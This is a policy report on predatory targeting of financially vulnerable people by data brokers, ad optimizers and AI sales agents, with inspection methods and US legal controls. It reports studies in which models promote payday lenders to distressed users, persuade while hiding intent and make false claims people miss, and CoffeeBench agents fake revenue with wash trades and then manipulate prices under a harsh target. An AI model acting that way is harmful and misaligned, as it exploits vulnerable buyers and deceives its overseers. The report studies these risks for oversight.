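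OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option. Its GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies, but was less likely to do so when the user was short of money than when the user had a comfortable budget. So a newer model isn't necessarily safer or more dangerous, and an inspector can't assume that the result for one company's assistant holds for another's.

The results also differ by type of vulnerability. The open models were less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than customers who said they did. They treated people with nobody to talk to much like everyone else. When the researchers told the models to hide their goal and sound neutral, the effect of anxiety disappeared in the open models, but the effect of money trouble stayed at about 10 points. An inspector who tested only for anxiety might therefore have cleared these models.

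Jiang and colleagues studied single replies to invented customers and didn't measure whether anyone would have taken the advice. Their study shows what many models will do when told to sell one option, before being trained on sales results as a company's optimizer might be.

A second test had more striking results but is weaker evidence that models single out vulnerable people. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated experiments from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) on how chatbots handle conflicts between users' interests and advertisers'. They told 12 models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe financial distress. Ten open models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in all 200.

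Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so they may have included a few warnings. A check of 30 replies suggested that these made up less than 2%. A bigger limitation is that every user in the experiment was short of money, so the models may have promoted the lenders just as readily to people who were comfortably off. The result does show that a user's distress seldom made the models refuse.

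### Optimizers that find people who benefit

The best objection to treating these results as evidence of harm is that people who badly need a product are also more likely to buy it. An optimizer working for a debt charity would learn to find people in debt, and one selling hearing aids would find people who are losing their hearing. Even a payday loan can save someone's home after a flood. A rule against reaching people in distress would also block offers that help them.

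The objection is correct that reaching vulnerable people is not harmful in itself. But the contact rule does not distinguish helpful contact from harmful contact, because it has no term for what happens to the buyer after the sale. If the chance of a sale and the company's profit stay the same, the optimizer makes the same choices whether a product costs each distressed buyer $400 in later fees or saves them $400.

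Whether optimization leads to harm therefore depends a lot on whether harmless behavior can also earn the reward. Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models in the therapy setting got high ratings without encouraging bad habits, and that asking the user questions tended to raise the rating. A company that profits from repeat fees may have no such alternative.

Refunds would bring the seller's interests closer to the buyer's only if they were very common. If the company in the example had to refund the $300 on nine out of ten sales to people in distress, contacting one of them would still bring in $1.80 on average and cost 50 cents. The company would stop contacting them only if it had to refund more than about 97% of those sales. An inspector therefore can't take a company's continued profit as a sign that its customers are satisfied.

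### Running the test

An inspector can test an optimizer by comparing how different groups fare, then removing data fields to see whom it reaches without them.

To compare people in distress with others, the inspector needs a way to identify them that doesn't rely on the optimizer's own data. Imana and colleagues used voter records as their outside source for comparing groups. The inspector could recruit volunteers who have sought help from a debt charity, along with similar people who have not. The comparison should cover whom the company contacted, what it offered and at what price, who bought, and how the buyers were doing some months later. If people in distress buy more and end up better off, the company has a good answer to the charge of exploiting them.

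A random sample would waste most of this effort. In the invented population, 1,000 random people would include about 20 in distress, and perhaps one of those would buy. If the inspector instead sampled 1,000 people in distress and 1,000 who were not, they would expect about 60 purchases from the first group and one from the second.

Pairing the tests, as these studies did, also helps. Running a comparable offer at the same time, as Imana and colleagues did, rules out differences in who happened to be online as an explanation for the result. For a chatbot or a system that writes its own messages, the inspector can send pairs of invented customers who differ in one sentence, like those of Jiang and colleagues. This can reveal a difference in the pitch, but finding out who buys and what it costs them requires real customers.

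If the groups fare differently, the inspector can find out which data is responsible by removing a field and training the optimizer again. Retraining is necessary because hiding the field from the finished system wouldn't show whether the optimizer can learn to use other data in its place. In the invented example, at 50 cents a contact, the results would be as follows.

| Data the optimizer has | People in distress contacted | Other people contacted | Sales to people in distress |
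|---|---|---|---|
| Distress label | 2,000 | 0 | 120 |
| Prepaid phones only | 1,200 | 9,800 | 72 |
| Neither | 2,000 | 98,000 | 120 |

After the inspector removes the distress label, the optimizer still reaches people in distress six times as often as others, so another field is acting as a proxy. Removing fields one at a time can miss a proxy. If prepaid phones and late-night browsing both point to the same people, removing either one may change little, so the inspector should also remove related fields together. If the system talks with customers, it may get the same information by asking them, as the chatbot in the study by Williams and colleagues learned to do.

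In the last row of the table, the optimizer has neither field and treats the two groups equally, but only by contacting everyone. All 2,000 people in distress get the offer and 120 of them buy it, just as they did when the company had the label. An inspector who looked only at the ratio between the groups would mistake this for a success.

At 70 cents a contact, the company would contact nobody without the two fields, because contacting a person at random brings in only about 65 cents. Removing the same fields when a contact costs 50 cents protects no one in distress, so the inspector has to run the test at the company's actual contact cost and run it again when that cost falls.

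## Assessing what AI agents add

EduTrek and its partner firms needed people to make more than 40 million phone calls about college. An AI agent could do much of a call center's work. It could choose the data, match the records, write to each person, talk with them and learn from the results. Ordinary software already did some of these tasks. An agent would change the conversation most, because even Expand's SaleMaker program needed an employee on every call.

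### Choosing and matching data

An AI agent can look for more leads, while a call center works through those it has bought. In October 2025, LiveRamp, which links marketers' own customer records with other companies' data, opened its tools to agents (LiveRamp, 2025). It also launched an AI search of its data marketplace and a tool that builds audience segments from plain-language requests.

The first two agents on LiveRamp's platform went live in March 2026, according to the advertising news site PPC Land (2026). One answers questions about ad performance, and the other builds audiences of healthcare providers for medical marketers. In June, LiveRamp started a pilot program for outside developers (PPC Land, 2026). Akkio, one of the four founding partners, offers an agent that finds an audience, builds the segment and prepares it for ads. These are ordinary marketing tasks, but a company looking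 for people short of money would need the same steps.

LiveRamp describes the agents' access as "governed". Its announcement says that customers use the tools in line with their own AI policies, and PPC Land adds that the AI provider's usage rules also apply. These rules would keep a payday lender's agent away from people in debt only if the lender or the AI provider had chosen to include such a limit. LiveRamp does restrict who can connect an agent. *Advancing the Foundation for Agentic Marketing* (Karasick, 2026), written for the company, says that LiveRamp was admitting only "a limited number of builders".

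On The Trade Desk's ad-buying platform, software can choose data without anyone fully describing the audience. The advertiser supplies a "seed" of data representing its most valuable customers, and the company's AI, Koa, adds segments of people who behave like them. According to The Trade Desk's product page *Audience Unlimited*, Koa can draw on hundreds of thousands of segments, and advertisers who use the product must leave this feature on. If LenderCo's most valuable customers are those who, like Becky, keep paying to postpone the due date, Koa could look for more people like Becky, even though nobody at either company had asked for people in distress. Epsilon's algorithms worked similarly years ago, but Koa has more segments to try, and trying them takes less work.

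The Trade Desk's figures don't show how much this helps. The company reports that ads using outside data won customers 46% more efficiently than ads without it, but advertisers who buy data may differ from those who don't. PPC Land's *Trade Desk says Koa AI in Zuma cuts CPAs* (2026) describes an average improvement of 32% in the cost of winning a customer across 62 campaigns, but this compares a new version of Koa with the old one and doesn't show how either compares with a person choosing the data. In August 2026, The Trade Desk and selected customers were still testing an assistant that directs separate agents to build audiences and create campaigns.

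Agents add least to matching records, because brokers and ad companies already use software to connect names with phones and browsers. New standards may make it easier for one company's agent to pass information to another's. Six advertising technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol in October 2025. IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, gathered seven components under the name AAMP in February 2026. LiveRamp contributed one of them, the User Context Protocol, which describes a person's identity and context as a list of 256 to 1,024 numbers. An inspector can tell what to ask about from a segment name like "Financially Challenged", but would have to test what an unlabeled list of numbers predicts.

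### Writing to each person

When contacting people is cheap, the value of their data to an agent depends mainly on whether a tailored message persuades them better than a good general one. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT messages matched to people's personality or politics influenced them more than general messages did, including in how much they would pay. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that in a debate experiment, GPT-4 with personalization had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing a person's agreement. Maier and colleagues describe the comparison as being with human debaters, so the figure combines the effect of the personal data with any other advantage GPT-4 had over people.

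*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of using personal data: giving the model each person's opinion and their reasons for it, training models on such details, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. All three had small effects compared with using a larger model or training a model to persuade. Telling the model to focus on providing information made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did.

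In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised more for charity than general ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. This is a problem for anyone who relies on broker data, because its labels are often wrong.

Researchers have not studied the question much. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

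Even a small effect could cover the cost of the data, though. In the invented example of a company contacting 2,000 people in distress, suppose a tailored pitch raised the share who bought from 6% to 6.6%. The company would make 12 more sales at $300 each, or $1.80 in extra revenue per person contacted. That is more than three times what LeapLab charged non-lenders for a loan application.

These experiments also provide little evidence about distress, because they mostly tested messages tailored to traits such as politics and personality. Mentioning an overdue bill might be much more persuasive, or it might make people suspicious. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether using a customer's money troubles in a pitch wins more sales. An experiment on real borrowers could test this, but it would be hard to run ethically.

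### Holding the conversation

The best evidence that AI could replace human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments with 6,923 people used written conversations to compare AI with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

In the experiment most relevant to sales, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years, and others talked with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give than the canvassers did, but its larger advantage was in how much each donor gave.

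On political questions, the AI moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours studying how it had beaten them.

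On the phone, much of the AI's advantage might therefore disappear, because a human caller can talk roughly as fast as an agent. But an agent that only matched champion debaters would probably still out-persuade most telemarketers, and a company could run many copies of it at once.

People were also poor at noticing when the AI was wrong. The share of its claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to change people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate. A borrower may therefore feel well informed after talking to a lender's agent but believe several false things.

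Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political views had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading is reassuring for elections, but a lender needs the effect to last only until the borrower signs, and Becky agreed to her loan in one visit to a website.

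The participants had volunteered to talk, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Many people would hang up on a stranger or delete the message much sooner.

### Hidden persuasion and open selling

An agent could also try to influence people who came to it for something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters, who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

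Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the hidden persuasion group. This happened even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and later added prompts about the economy to the home page.

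Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. On the researchers' fuller measure of opinion, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Even if all of the hidden effect came from the 60% who encountered the topic, the open conversation would still have had about six times the effect on each person. The chatbot could raise basic income only in passing, at most once per conversation, which is a weak way to change someone's mind.

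This result is less reassuring about loans than about politics, because people who need money bring up the subject themselves. A better comparison is the shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored.

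| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbot made little difference until the researchers told it to persuade. The labels didn't significantly reduce its influence, so disclosure looks like a weak control. When the chatbot hid its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but they were also less likely to notice.

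Persuasion changed which book people chose but didn't clearly make them value it more. When offered a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. So the experiment is better evidence that an agent could steer a borrower from a cheap loan to an expensive one than that it could talk someone into borrowing. Choosing a free book is also a much smaller decision than taking out a loan.

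In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to invest a small bonus they believed was real. Those who had talked with Gemini 3 Pro were more likely to switch their preference to the fund it favored, and to invest the bonus, than those who had read cards favoring one fund.

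Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, didn't raise either of these rates significantly above what it achieved with only a hidden goal. Yet in the political conversations, where the researchers counted such tactics, the instruction raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%. Across the study, the frequency of manipulation did not consistently predict its success. An inspector who searches transcripts for threats and guilt trips should therefore also check what people agreed to.

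### Learning from the result

A call center usually improves its pitch slowly. ITT's Pain Funnel, for example, began with one recruiter, and other recruiters had to learn it. If an AI agent finds a line that sells, the company can use it in every conversation straight away.

T3's optimizer already learned from which applications became loans, but it didn't write the pitch. An agent could adjust whom it contacts and what it tells them at the same time. Karasick describes a similar loop for LiveRamp's customers, in which measurements of past ads trigger an agent's next action. Like T3's loop, this one doesn't account for harm to buyers unless someone measures it.

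A company that replaced staff with AI agents would also have fewer people who could object or testify. LeapLab's chief executive resigned after learning about the unauthorized charges, and employees' emails and training documents helped investigators in several of these cases. But the company could be required to keep a complete record of every conversation, which few call centers do.

### Criminals, sales targets and unprompted exploitation

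A criminal could use an agent to rob vulnerable people, a lawful company could harm them by giving an agent a narrow sales target, or an agent could start exploiting them without anyone asking it to. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

Criminals using agents to buy and work through broker data is mainly a forecast. Ideal Financial and the fraudulent clients of Epsilon ran their schemes with staff and ordinary software. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to ease the shortage of workers that has held scams back, which is plausible given how many people these schemes needed. There is some evidence that AI can write a convincing scam. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers in California, and some of them clicked on the links. The experiment didn't test whether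 an agent could choose its victims from a broker's data.

Narrow sales targets are already common, since advertisers routinely tell software to get as many sales as it can for the money. Simulations give a clearer idea of what an agent might do under more pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents ran competing companies in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents were just trying to earn as much as possible. They then gave the agents running two coffee roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, and told each one that it would lose its role if it missed the target and that nothing else counted. Career Education's telemarketers had worked under a similar threat.

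In all three runs where GPT-6 Astra managed both roasters, they sold each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could report the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused such trades every time, so the outcome depended heavily on which model the other company used.

Adding one sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades. In a version with a profit target, the researchers changed the accounting rules so that the trades no longer paid. The trades became rare, but two GPT-6 Astra agents began manipulating the market price that the new rules relied on. A company that changes an agent's target therefore has to check what the agent does next.

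*CoffeeBench* is about false accounts rather than vulnerable customers. A one-sentence instruction also doesn't always work. When Wu and colleagues told models acting as travel assistants to serve only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 usually recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often than it had before. Still, a company can easily avoid setting a harsh target without a prohibition.

Agents that start exploiting people on their own have appeared only in simulations, such as the one by Williams and colleagues. Simpler systems, including Epsilon's algorithms, have picked out real victims. The idea that an agent would also buy data to find such people is a forecast.

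Some evidence points the other way. Without the extra instruction, the models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive flight to 49% of poorer users and 64% of richer ones. But Wu and colleagues had not trained these models on sales, and a model that recommends expensive options to poorer customers less often might stop doing so if pressuring them earned more. In *CoffeeBench*, the most profitable agent pushed hardest on the farmers, who had only two roasters to sell to. It paid them about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. This is ordinary hard bargaining, but nobody had told the agent to look for a trading partner with few alternatives.

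### Whether brokers still matter

Limits on data brokers would achieve little if companies could easily get the same information elsewhere, and chatbots are one alternative source. Someone who tells a chatbot that they can't pay the rent gives its operator, for free, information that is more recent and reliable than a broker's guess. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to Maier and colleagues.

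Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans in 71% of trials when instructed to promote the lenders. The researchers wrote those instructions, so the study did not test ChatGPT's real ads. But it does show that a lender might reach people in distress through a chatbot without buying a list from a data broker. A rule limited to data brokers would not cover this, because the chatbot's operator deals with its users directly.

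Users can protect themselves to some extent. Maier and colleagues tested ten open models and found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 1% of trials instead of 47%. But the researchers did not expect informed users or price-comparison sites to solve the problem of payday lenders. Someone who needs cash the same day may not ask for a comparison first.

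But most lenders and colleges don't run a popular chatbot, so they have to find strangers, and a broker or lead generator can supply names and phone numbers. Even a chatbot's operator knows only what users mention. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, two-fifths of participants went eight weeks without a conversation that gave the chatbot a natural opening to discuss basic income. Money trouble probably comes up more often, but some people will never mention it to a chatbot.

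Stolen data is mainly an alternative for criminals, since a lawful company would struggle to explain its source to an auditor. Yet criminals have still paid for data. Ideal Financial bought loan applications for years, and an alleged identity theft operation kept buying data from Court Ventures. They presumably got something stolen records lacked, such as evidence that a person had recently asked for a loan. But those purchases are more than ten years old, and stolen data may have become a better substitute since then.

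The objection is therefore strongest for companies that run chatbots and for criminals with plenty of stolen records. It is much weaker for ordinary companies that want to reach people they have never dealt with. Such companies bought many of the leads in the payday loan and college cases.

### Where an agent still needs permission

Even a very persuasive agent has to reach people first. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that logins and identity checks still control access to the platforms where it might do that. An agent that buys data and uses it to sell something needs several companies to cooperate.

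| What the agent needs | Who can refuse | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a data marketplace or ad platform | The platform | LiveRamp admitted only a limited number of agent developers in 2026 |
| A contract for the data | The broker or lead generator | Equifax sold lists to a company that resold them to debt relief firms |
| A way to pay for data and collect money | Banks and payment processors | Processors closed more than 20 of Ideal's accounts, but Ideal opened others through shell companies |
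| A way to call or write to people | Phone and email companies, and the people themselves | EduTrek made millions of illegal calls and could not prove that people had consented |

Several of these companies had good reason to refuse, and sometimes did. The refusals failed mainly because the buyer came back under another name or went through a middleman. An agent could fill in a new application faster than Ideal's staff could, so a refusal has to apply to the people behind a company as well as its name, which depends on identity checks.

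An agent on a lender's own website needs less help, because the visitor starts the conversation. But the lender may have paid for the ad or lead that brought the visitor there, in which case the company that sold it can set conditions and ask where the visitor will end up. The FTC later required a similar check in the other direction, when it made Career Education ask where its leads had come from.

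Requiring these permissions works best against criminals, who have to hide their identity to get them. A lawful company can get all of them honestly, and its agent then works under the company's name. The agent can then exploit people without breaking into anything, whether it is pursuing a harmful sales target or acting unasked. Checking the buyer's identity won't prevent this, so the seller also has to limit what the buyer may do with the data, and someone has to check what the agent did with it.

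## Deciding who may buy data and for what purpose

A company that sells data about people in need can check who the buyer is, limit what the buyer uses the data for, stop the buyer from passing it on, and watch what happens afterward. US law requires much of this for credit reports. For leads and marketing lists, these safeguards depend mostly on contracts and regulators' advice.

### Checking the buyer

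FTC staff advise companies that sell leads to vet buyers before dealing with them, and to find out whether a buyer has faced legal action for misusing people's data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act is stricter with credit bureaus, requiring them to make a reasonable effort to verify a new buyer's identity and purpose. A buyer who gets a report under false pretenses commits a crime, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Limited Credit-related Purposes for which Reports are Available*.

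Before the act passed, Congress had heard how easily someone could buy this data by lying. A reporter had invented a company, claimed to be offering credit, and asked 20 credit bureaus for reports. Ten supplied one, according to a 2024 account by the CFPB.

A swindler needs only one careless broker to buy data. If each broker independently had a 90% chance of refusing, a swindler who tried 20 would still have an 88% chance of finding one that would sell. Applying to 20 brokers used to take some effort, but an AI agent could do it in minutes, so one broker's caution protects few people unless the others are careful too.

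Vetting adds little to the cost of a large sale because the seller checks each buyer once, no matter how many records the buyer wants. Sequoia One earned about $250,000 by selling bank details to Ideal Financial, so a $1,000 background check would have cost 0.4% of those earnings. But the cheapest mental health data that brokers offered Joanne Kim was $275, less than a third of the cost of the same check. Strict vetting would therefore price out many small buyers, including honest ones such as researchers and local shops.

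The check has to cover a company's owners and managers, and a reseller's customers, to catch buyers like Ideal or Direct Lending Source. A buyer that claims to be a lender should be able to show a state lending license. Asking for one might have exposed Ideal, because the FTC argued that its leaders had posed as a lender. Requiring a license would also have excluded many of the lenders at the top of T3's ping tree, which claimed that state law didn't apply to them.

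Even a buyer that passes these checks rarely needs everything the seller has. The FTC staff reported that some aggregators would sell Social Security or bank account numbers only for making loans. The Online Lenders Alliance, a trade association, had published rules against mishandling such data. The staff thought such rules would work only if the association expelled violators and reported them to the FTC.

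### Permissible purposes and firm offers

Checking a buyer's identity doesn't show what the buyer will do with the data. For credit reports, federal law limits the purposes. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* (2020) lets a bureau supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other", which include a court order, the person's written instructions, and decisions about credit, insurance or a job. The buyer can't then use the report for something else.

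Usually the person starts the process by applying for something. The main exception, as McGlinchey's *Deep Dive into Consumer Finance* explains, is prescreened lists, which lenders use to approach people who haven't applied. In return, the lender must make each of them a firm offer and honor it if that person still meets the criteria used to choose them.

This condition is useful because it's expensive to fake. If a swindler buys 10,000 names and 2% of those people accept the $500 loan in the letter, the swindler has to lend $100,000. A seller can also check the condition without knowing the buyer's motives, by asking to see the letters and confirming that the buyer made the loans. If Equifax had asked for copies of Direct Lending Source's letters, it should have seen that the company had no loans to offer.

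The condition also stops a debt charity, which has no credit to offer, from buying a prescreened list of people who are behind on their bills, even to give them free advice. And it doesn't limit the price of the loan, so LenderCo could satisfy it by offering everyone on the list the same $500 loan that cost Becky $700 in interest and fees.

### The CFPB's withdrawn proposal

In December 2024 the CFPB proposed extending these limits to many more data brokers. A broker that sold data on people's credit history, credit score, debt payments, income or "financial tier" would generally have been treated as selling credit reports, whatever the buyer's purpose, so it could have sold a segment like "Financially Challenged" only for a permissible purpose. A lender could still have bought the segment to make firm offers of credit, but a seller of debt relief could not have.

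The proposal also dealt with a way around the act. A credit bureau can run an ad campaign for a client without handing over any names, so the client never technically receives a report. Under the proposal, helping a client profit from the data this way would have counted as supplying a report.

The other way to avoid the act is to sell averages. The CFPB proposed three options for data with the names removed. Under one, an average drawn from credit files would have counted as a credit report if a company used it to decide whether to market to a particular person. For example, a lender could not have used a ZIP code's average income, taken from a credit bureau's files, to choose which addresses to write to. Researchers could still have studied the averages, and lenders could have used them to build credit scoring models.

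However, the proposal would probably have missed the worst case involving marketing lists. Epsilon used records of purchases and donations to predict who would answer scam letters, but the four kinds of data don't include such records. They don't include a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease either. The proposal mainly targeted data about money trouble, and would have left alone much of the trade in data about illness and gullibility.

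To address concerns about fraud prevention, the CFPB would still have let companies use reports to stop fraud in connection with a permissible purpose, such as a loan or bank account application. This would have protected the most important checks, but a company that checked identities for any other reason would have needed another source of data.

The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, citing a change in its own policy and the doubts about its legal authority. It said it would propose a new rule if it decided one was necessary.

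### What states can do instead

About half the states have their own credit reporting laws. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, compares them in *Regulate Data Brokers Using State Fair Credit Reporting Laws or DELETE Acts* (2026). In 11 states, the laws define a credit report and a credit bureau as federal law does, or similarly. The center argues that states with such broad laws could do what the CFPB did not, by adopting the agency's reading through regulations or guidance.

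Among the other states' laws, Vermont's may be the easiest to apply to marketing lists, because its definition of a credit report doesn't depend on what the data is for. Washington's definition specifically excludes such lists. The laws in Connecticut, Massachusetts and several other states cover only credit information, so they wouldn't cover a list of people with cancer. A state without a suitable law could pass one that lets residents demand deletion of their data, as California has done.

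The National Consumer Law Center also points out that a broker that denies being a credit bureau can't claim two legal protections that credit bureaus get. The federal act shields credit bureaus from some state lawsuits over defamation and invasion of privacy, and many state privacy laws exempt companies that the act covers. A state attorney general could use this to make a broker choose which set of rules to follow.

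The main legal risk for states is that the federal act overrides some state laws. The CFPB argued in *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that the act overrides most state rules on credit reporting. It warned that companies would otherwise face more than 50 sets of rules, and that lenders might charge more because they could no longer compare borrowers across the country. This is a reasonable concern about the reports lenders use to approve loans, but it is a weak objection to a limit on marketing lists, because such a limit would leave those reports unchanged.

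The CFPB's view isn't binding. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) notes that courts will decide whether each state law survives, and the CFPB itself listed three appeals court rulings that contradict its view. States should be careful with prescreened lists, because Congress named them among the subjects on which federal law overrides state law. In 2009 a federal appeals court threw out a mortgage lender's state-law claims against credit bureaus for this reason. A state law is more likely to survive if it regulates files that brokers compiled from other sources.

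### Limiting resale

The mortgage lender in the 2009 case sued over trigger leads. When someone applies for a mortgage, the lender asks a credit bureau for the applicant's credit report. The bureau can then sell news of the application, called a trigger lead, to competing lenders, sometimes "dozens or even hundreds of times", according to Law360's *How Prohibiting Trigger Leads May Affect Mortgage Marketing* (2025). Applicants can then get calls from companies they have never heard of.

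Several states had tried to regulate these callers, for example by making them disclose that they had no connection with the applicant's lender. That approach requires a state to watch every company that buys the leads. The U.S. Congress' *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act* (2025) instead limits whom the bureaus can sell to. A bureau can sell a mortgage trigger lead only to a company that makes a firm offer. The company must also have the applicant's consent, have made or be servicing their current mortgage, or be a bank or credit union where they have an account.

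The law took effect on March 4, 2026, according to Hunton's *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Amends FCRA*. It is probably the easiest of these controls to enforce, because a regulator can compare a few bureaus' sales records with the documents their buyers filed. It may also reduce competition among mortgage lenders. A new lender with a cheaper loan can no longer use these leads to reach an applicant who hasn't consented, but the applicant's own bank can. Congress asked the GAO to study only part of this question, the value of trigger leads that arrive by text message.

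The law covers only mortgages, which is a bigger problem for people short of money. A credit bureau can still sell news of a credit card or car loan application to any company that makes a firm offer. The law also doesn't apply to a website that learns of a mortgage application from its own form rather than from a bureau.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, tried to limit the resale of personal data by tightening the rules on consent to calls. US law bans most calls made with an automatic dialer or an artificial voice unless the person has agreed beforehand. Lead generators often got this consent for a long list of "marketing partners" at once. One company listed more than 5,000 potential callers on a separate web page. A rule the FCC adopted in 2023 would have required separate consent for each seller and limited the calls to the same subject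 as the website.

The Eleventh Circuit's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) struck the rule down one business day before it was due to take effect. Congress had required "prior express consent", and the court found that a person can clearly consent to calls from several companies at once. The FCC's lawyer agreed that, without the rule, someone could consent on a mortgage website to calls from a home repair firm. The court didn't decide whether the rule was good policy, so Congress could still require separate consent for each seller, though a court might then have to consider the free speech objections that the Eleventh Circuit left open.

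The Insurance Marketing Coalition's *Court Vacates FCC's New TCPA One-to-One and Logically and Topically Associated Rules* (2025) argued that the rule would have reduced consumers' choice and burdened small businesses. This is partly right, because people who use a comparison site want to hear from several companies. But they could easily tick a box for each of five lenders, and almost nobody would tick 5,000, so the rule would have hurt honest comparison sites much less than companies that sold the same phone number to many buyers.

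The rule restricted calls rather than sales of data, so a company could still have bought the lead and sent a letter or shown the person an ad. The ruling left in place the FTC's separate telemarketing rule, which EduTrek broke.

For most other data, any ban on resale exists only in the seller's contract. To enforce it, the seller must be able to trace where a record went. According to the FTC staff, a tracking code on each lead can show which companies bought and sold it. But a buyer that plans to break its contract can copy the name and phone number into a new file without the code.

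### Planted records, audits and cut-offs

A seller can catch some of these buyers by planting decoys, as Tim Madsen's company did with fake loan applications. If the seller gives every buyer different decoys, misuse of a decoy points to the buyer who received it. In a ping tree, several bidders may see the same application, so the seller has to show some decoys to only one bidder.

The number of decoys needed depends on what share of the records the buyer misuses. Ideal tried to charge every account in a batch, so a single decoy with a working bank account would have exposed it. If a buyer misuses one record in ten at random, the seller needs 22 decoys to have a 90% chance of catching it, or about 230 if the buyer misuses one in a hundred. Even 230 decoys would be a tiny part of a list of 100,000 names, so they cost little as long as the seller doesn't charge for them.

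Decoys work best against theft, unauthorized calls and resale. Buyers can sometimes spot them because companies already check whether applicants live at the addresses they give, so a decoy needs a believable history. A decoy also reveals nothing if the buyer only uses the data to train a model or to find similar people elsewhere. If a decoy receives a lawful loan offer, the data seller learns the loan's price but not whether the loan would have harmed a real borrower.

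Audits can cover some of what decoys miss, because an auditor can ask for the buyer's ads, call recordings and sales results. But a contractual right to audit does little unless its holder acts on what the audits find, which Career Education often failed to do with its lead generators.

The usual sanction is to cut the buyer off, which also costs the seller money. LeapLab might have lost half its income by refusing to deal with non-lenders. That gives a seller a strong reason not to look closely at its buyers, so someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales should decide when to cut one off. Cutting off a buyer also doesn't recover data it has already copied. A seller can prevent that copying by sending the buyer's letters or placing the ads itself, so that the buyer learns someone's name only if they reply.

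### Adapting the controls to AI agents

Each of these controls needs some changes when the buyer is an AI agent. The proposed changes below are based on the rules for human buyers.

Every agent should have a named person who certifies the purpose of its purchases and is responsible if the certificate is false. Otherwise, a company could claim that nobody lied, because the agent chose the wording. A named person would also have a reason to find out what the agent is doing, since not asking didn't protect the manager in the Ideal case. A dishonest company could name someone with no money or authority, so the seller should insist on a manager who can shut the agent down.

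The seller should log every query the buyer's agent makes and every answer it receives, and should keep the log itself because the buyer would have a reason to edit it. An agent that asks for people with prepaid phones, then people who browse late at night, then people who fit both descriptions may be working out a proxy for distress. Each query looks harmless by itself, but an inspector could see the pattern in the log. The log would also contain the buyer's marketing plans, so the seller would have to keep it from the buyer's competitors.

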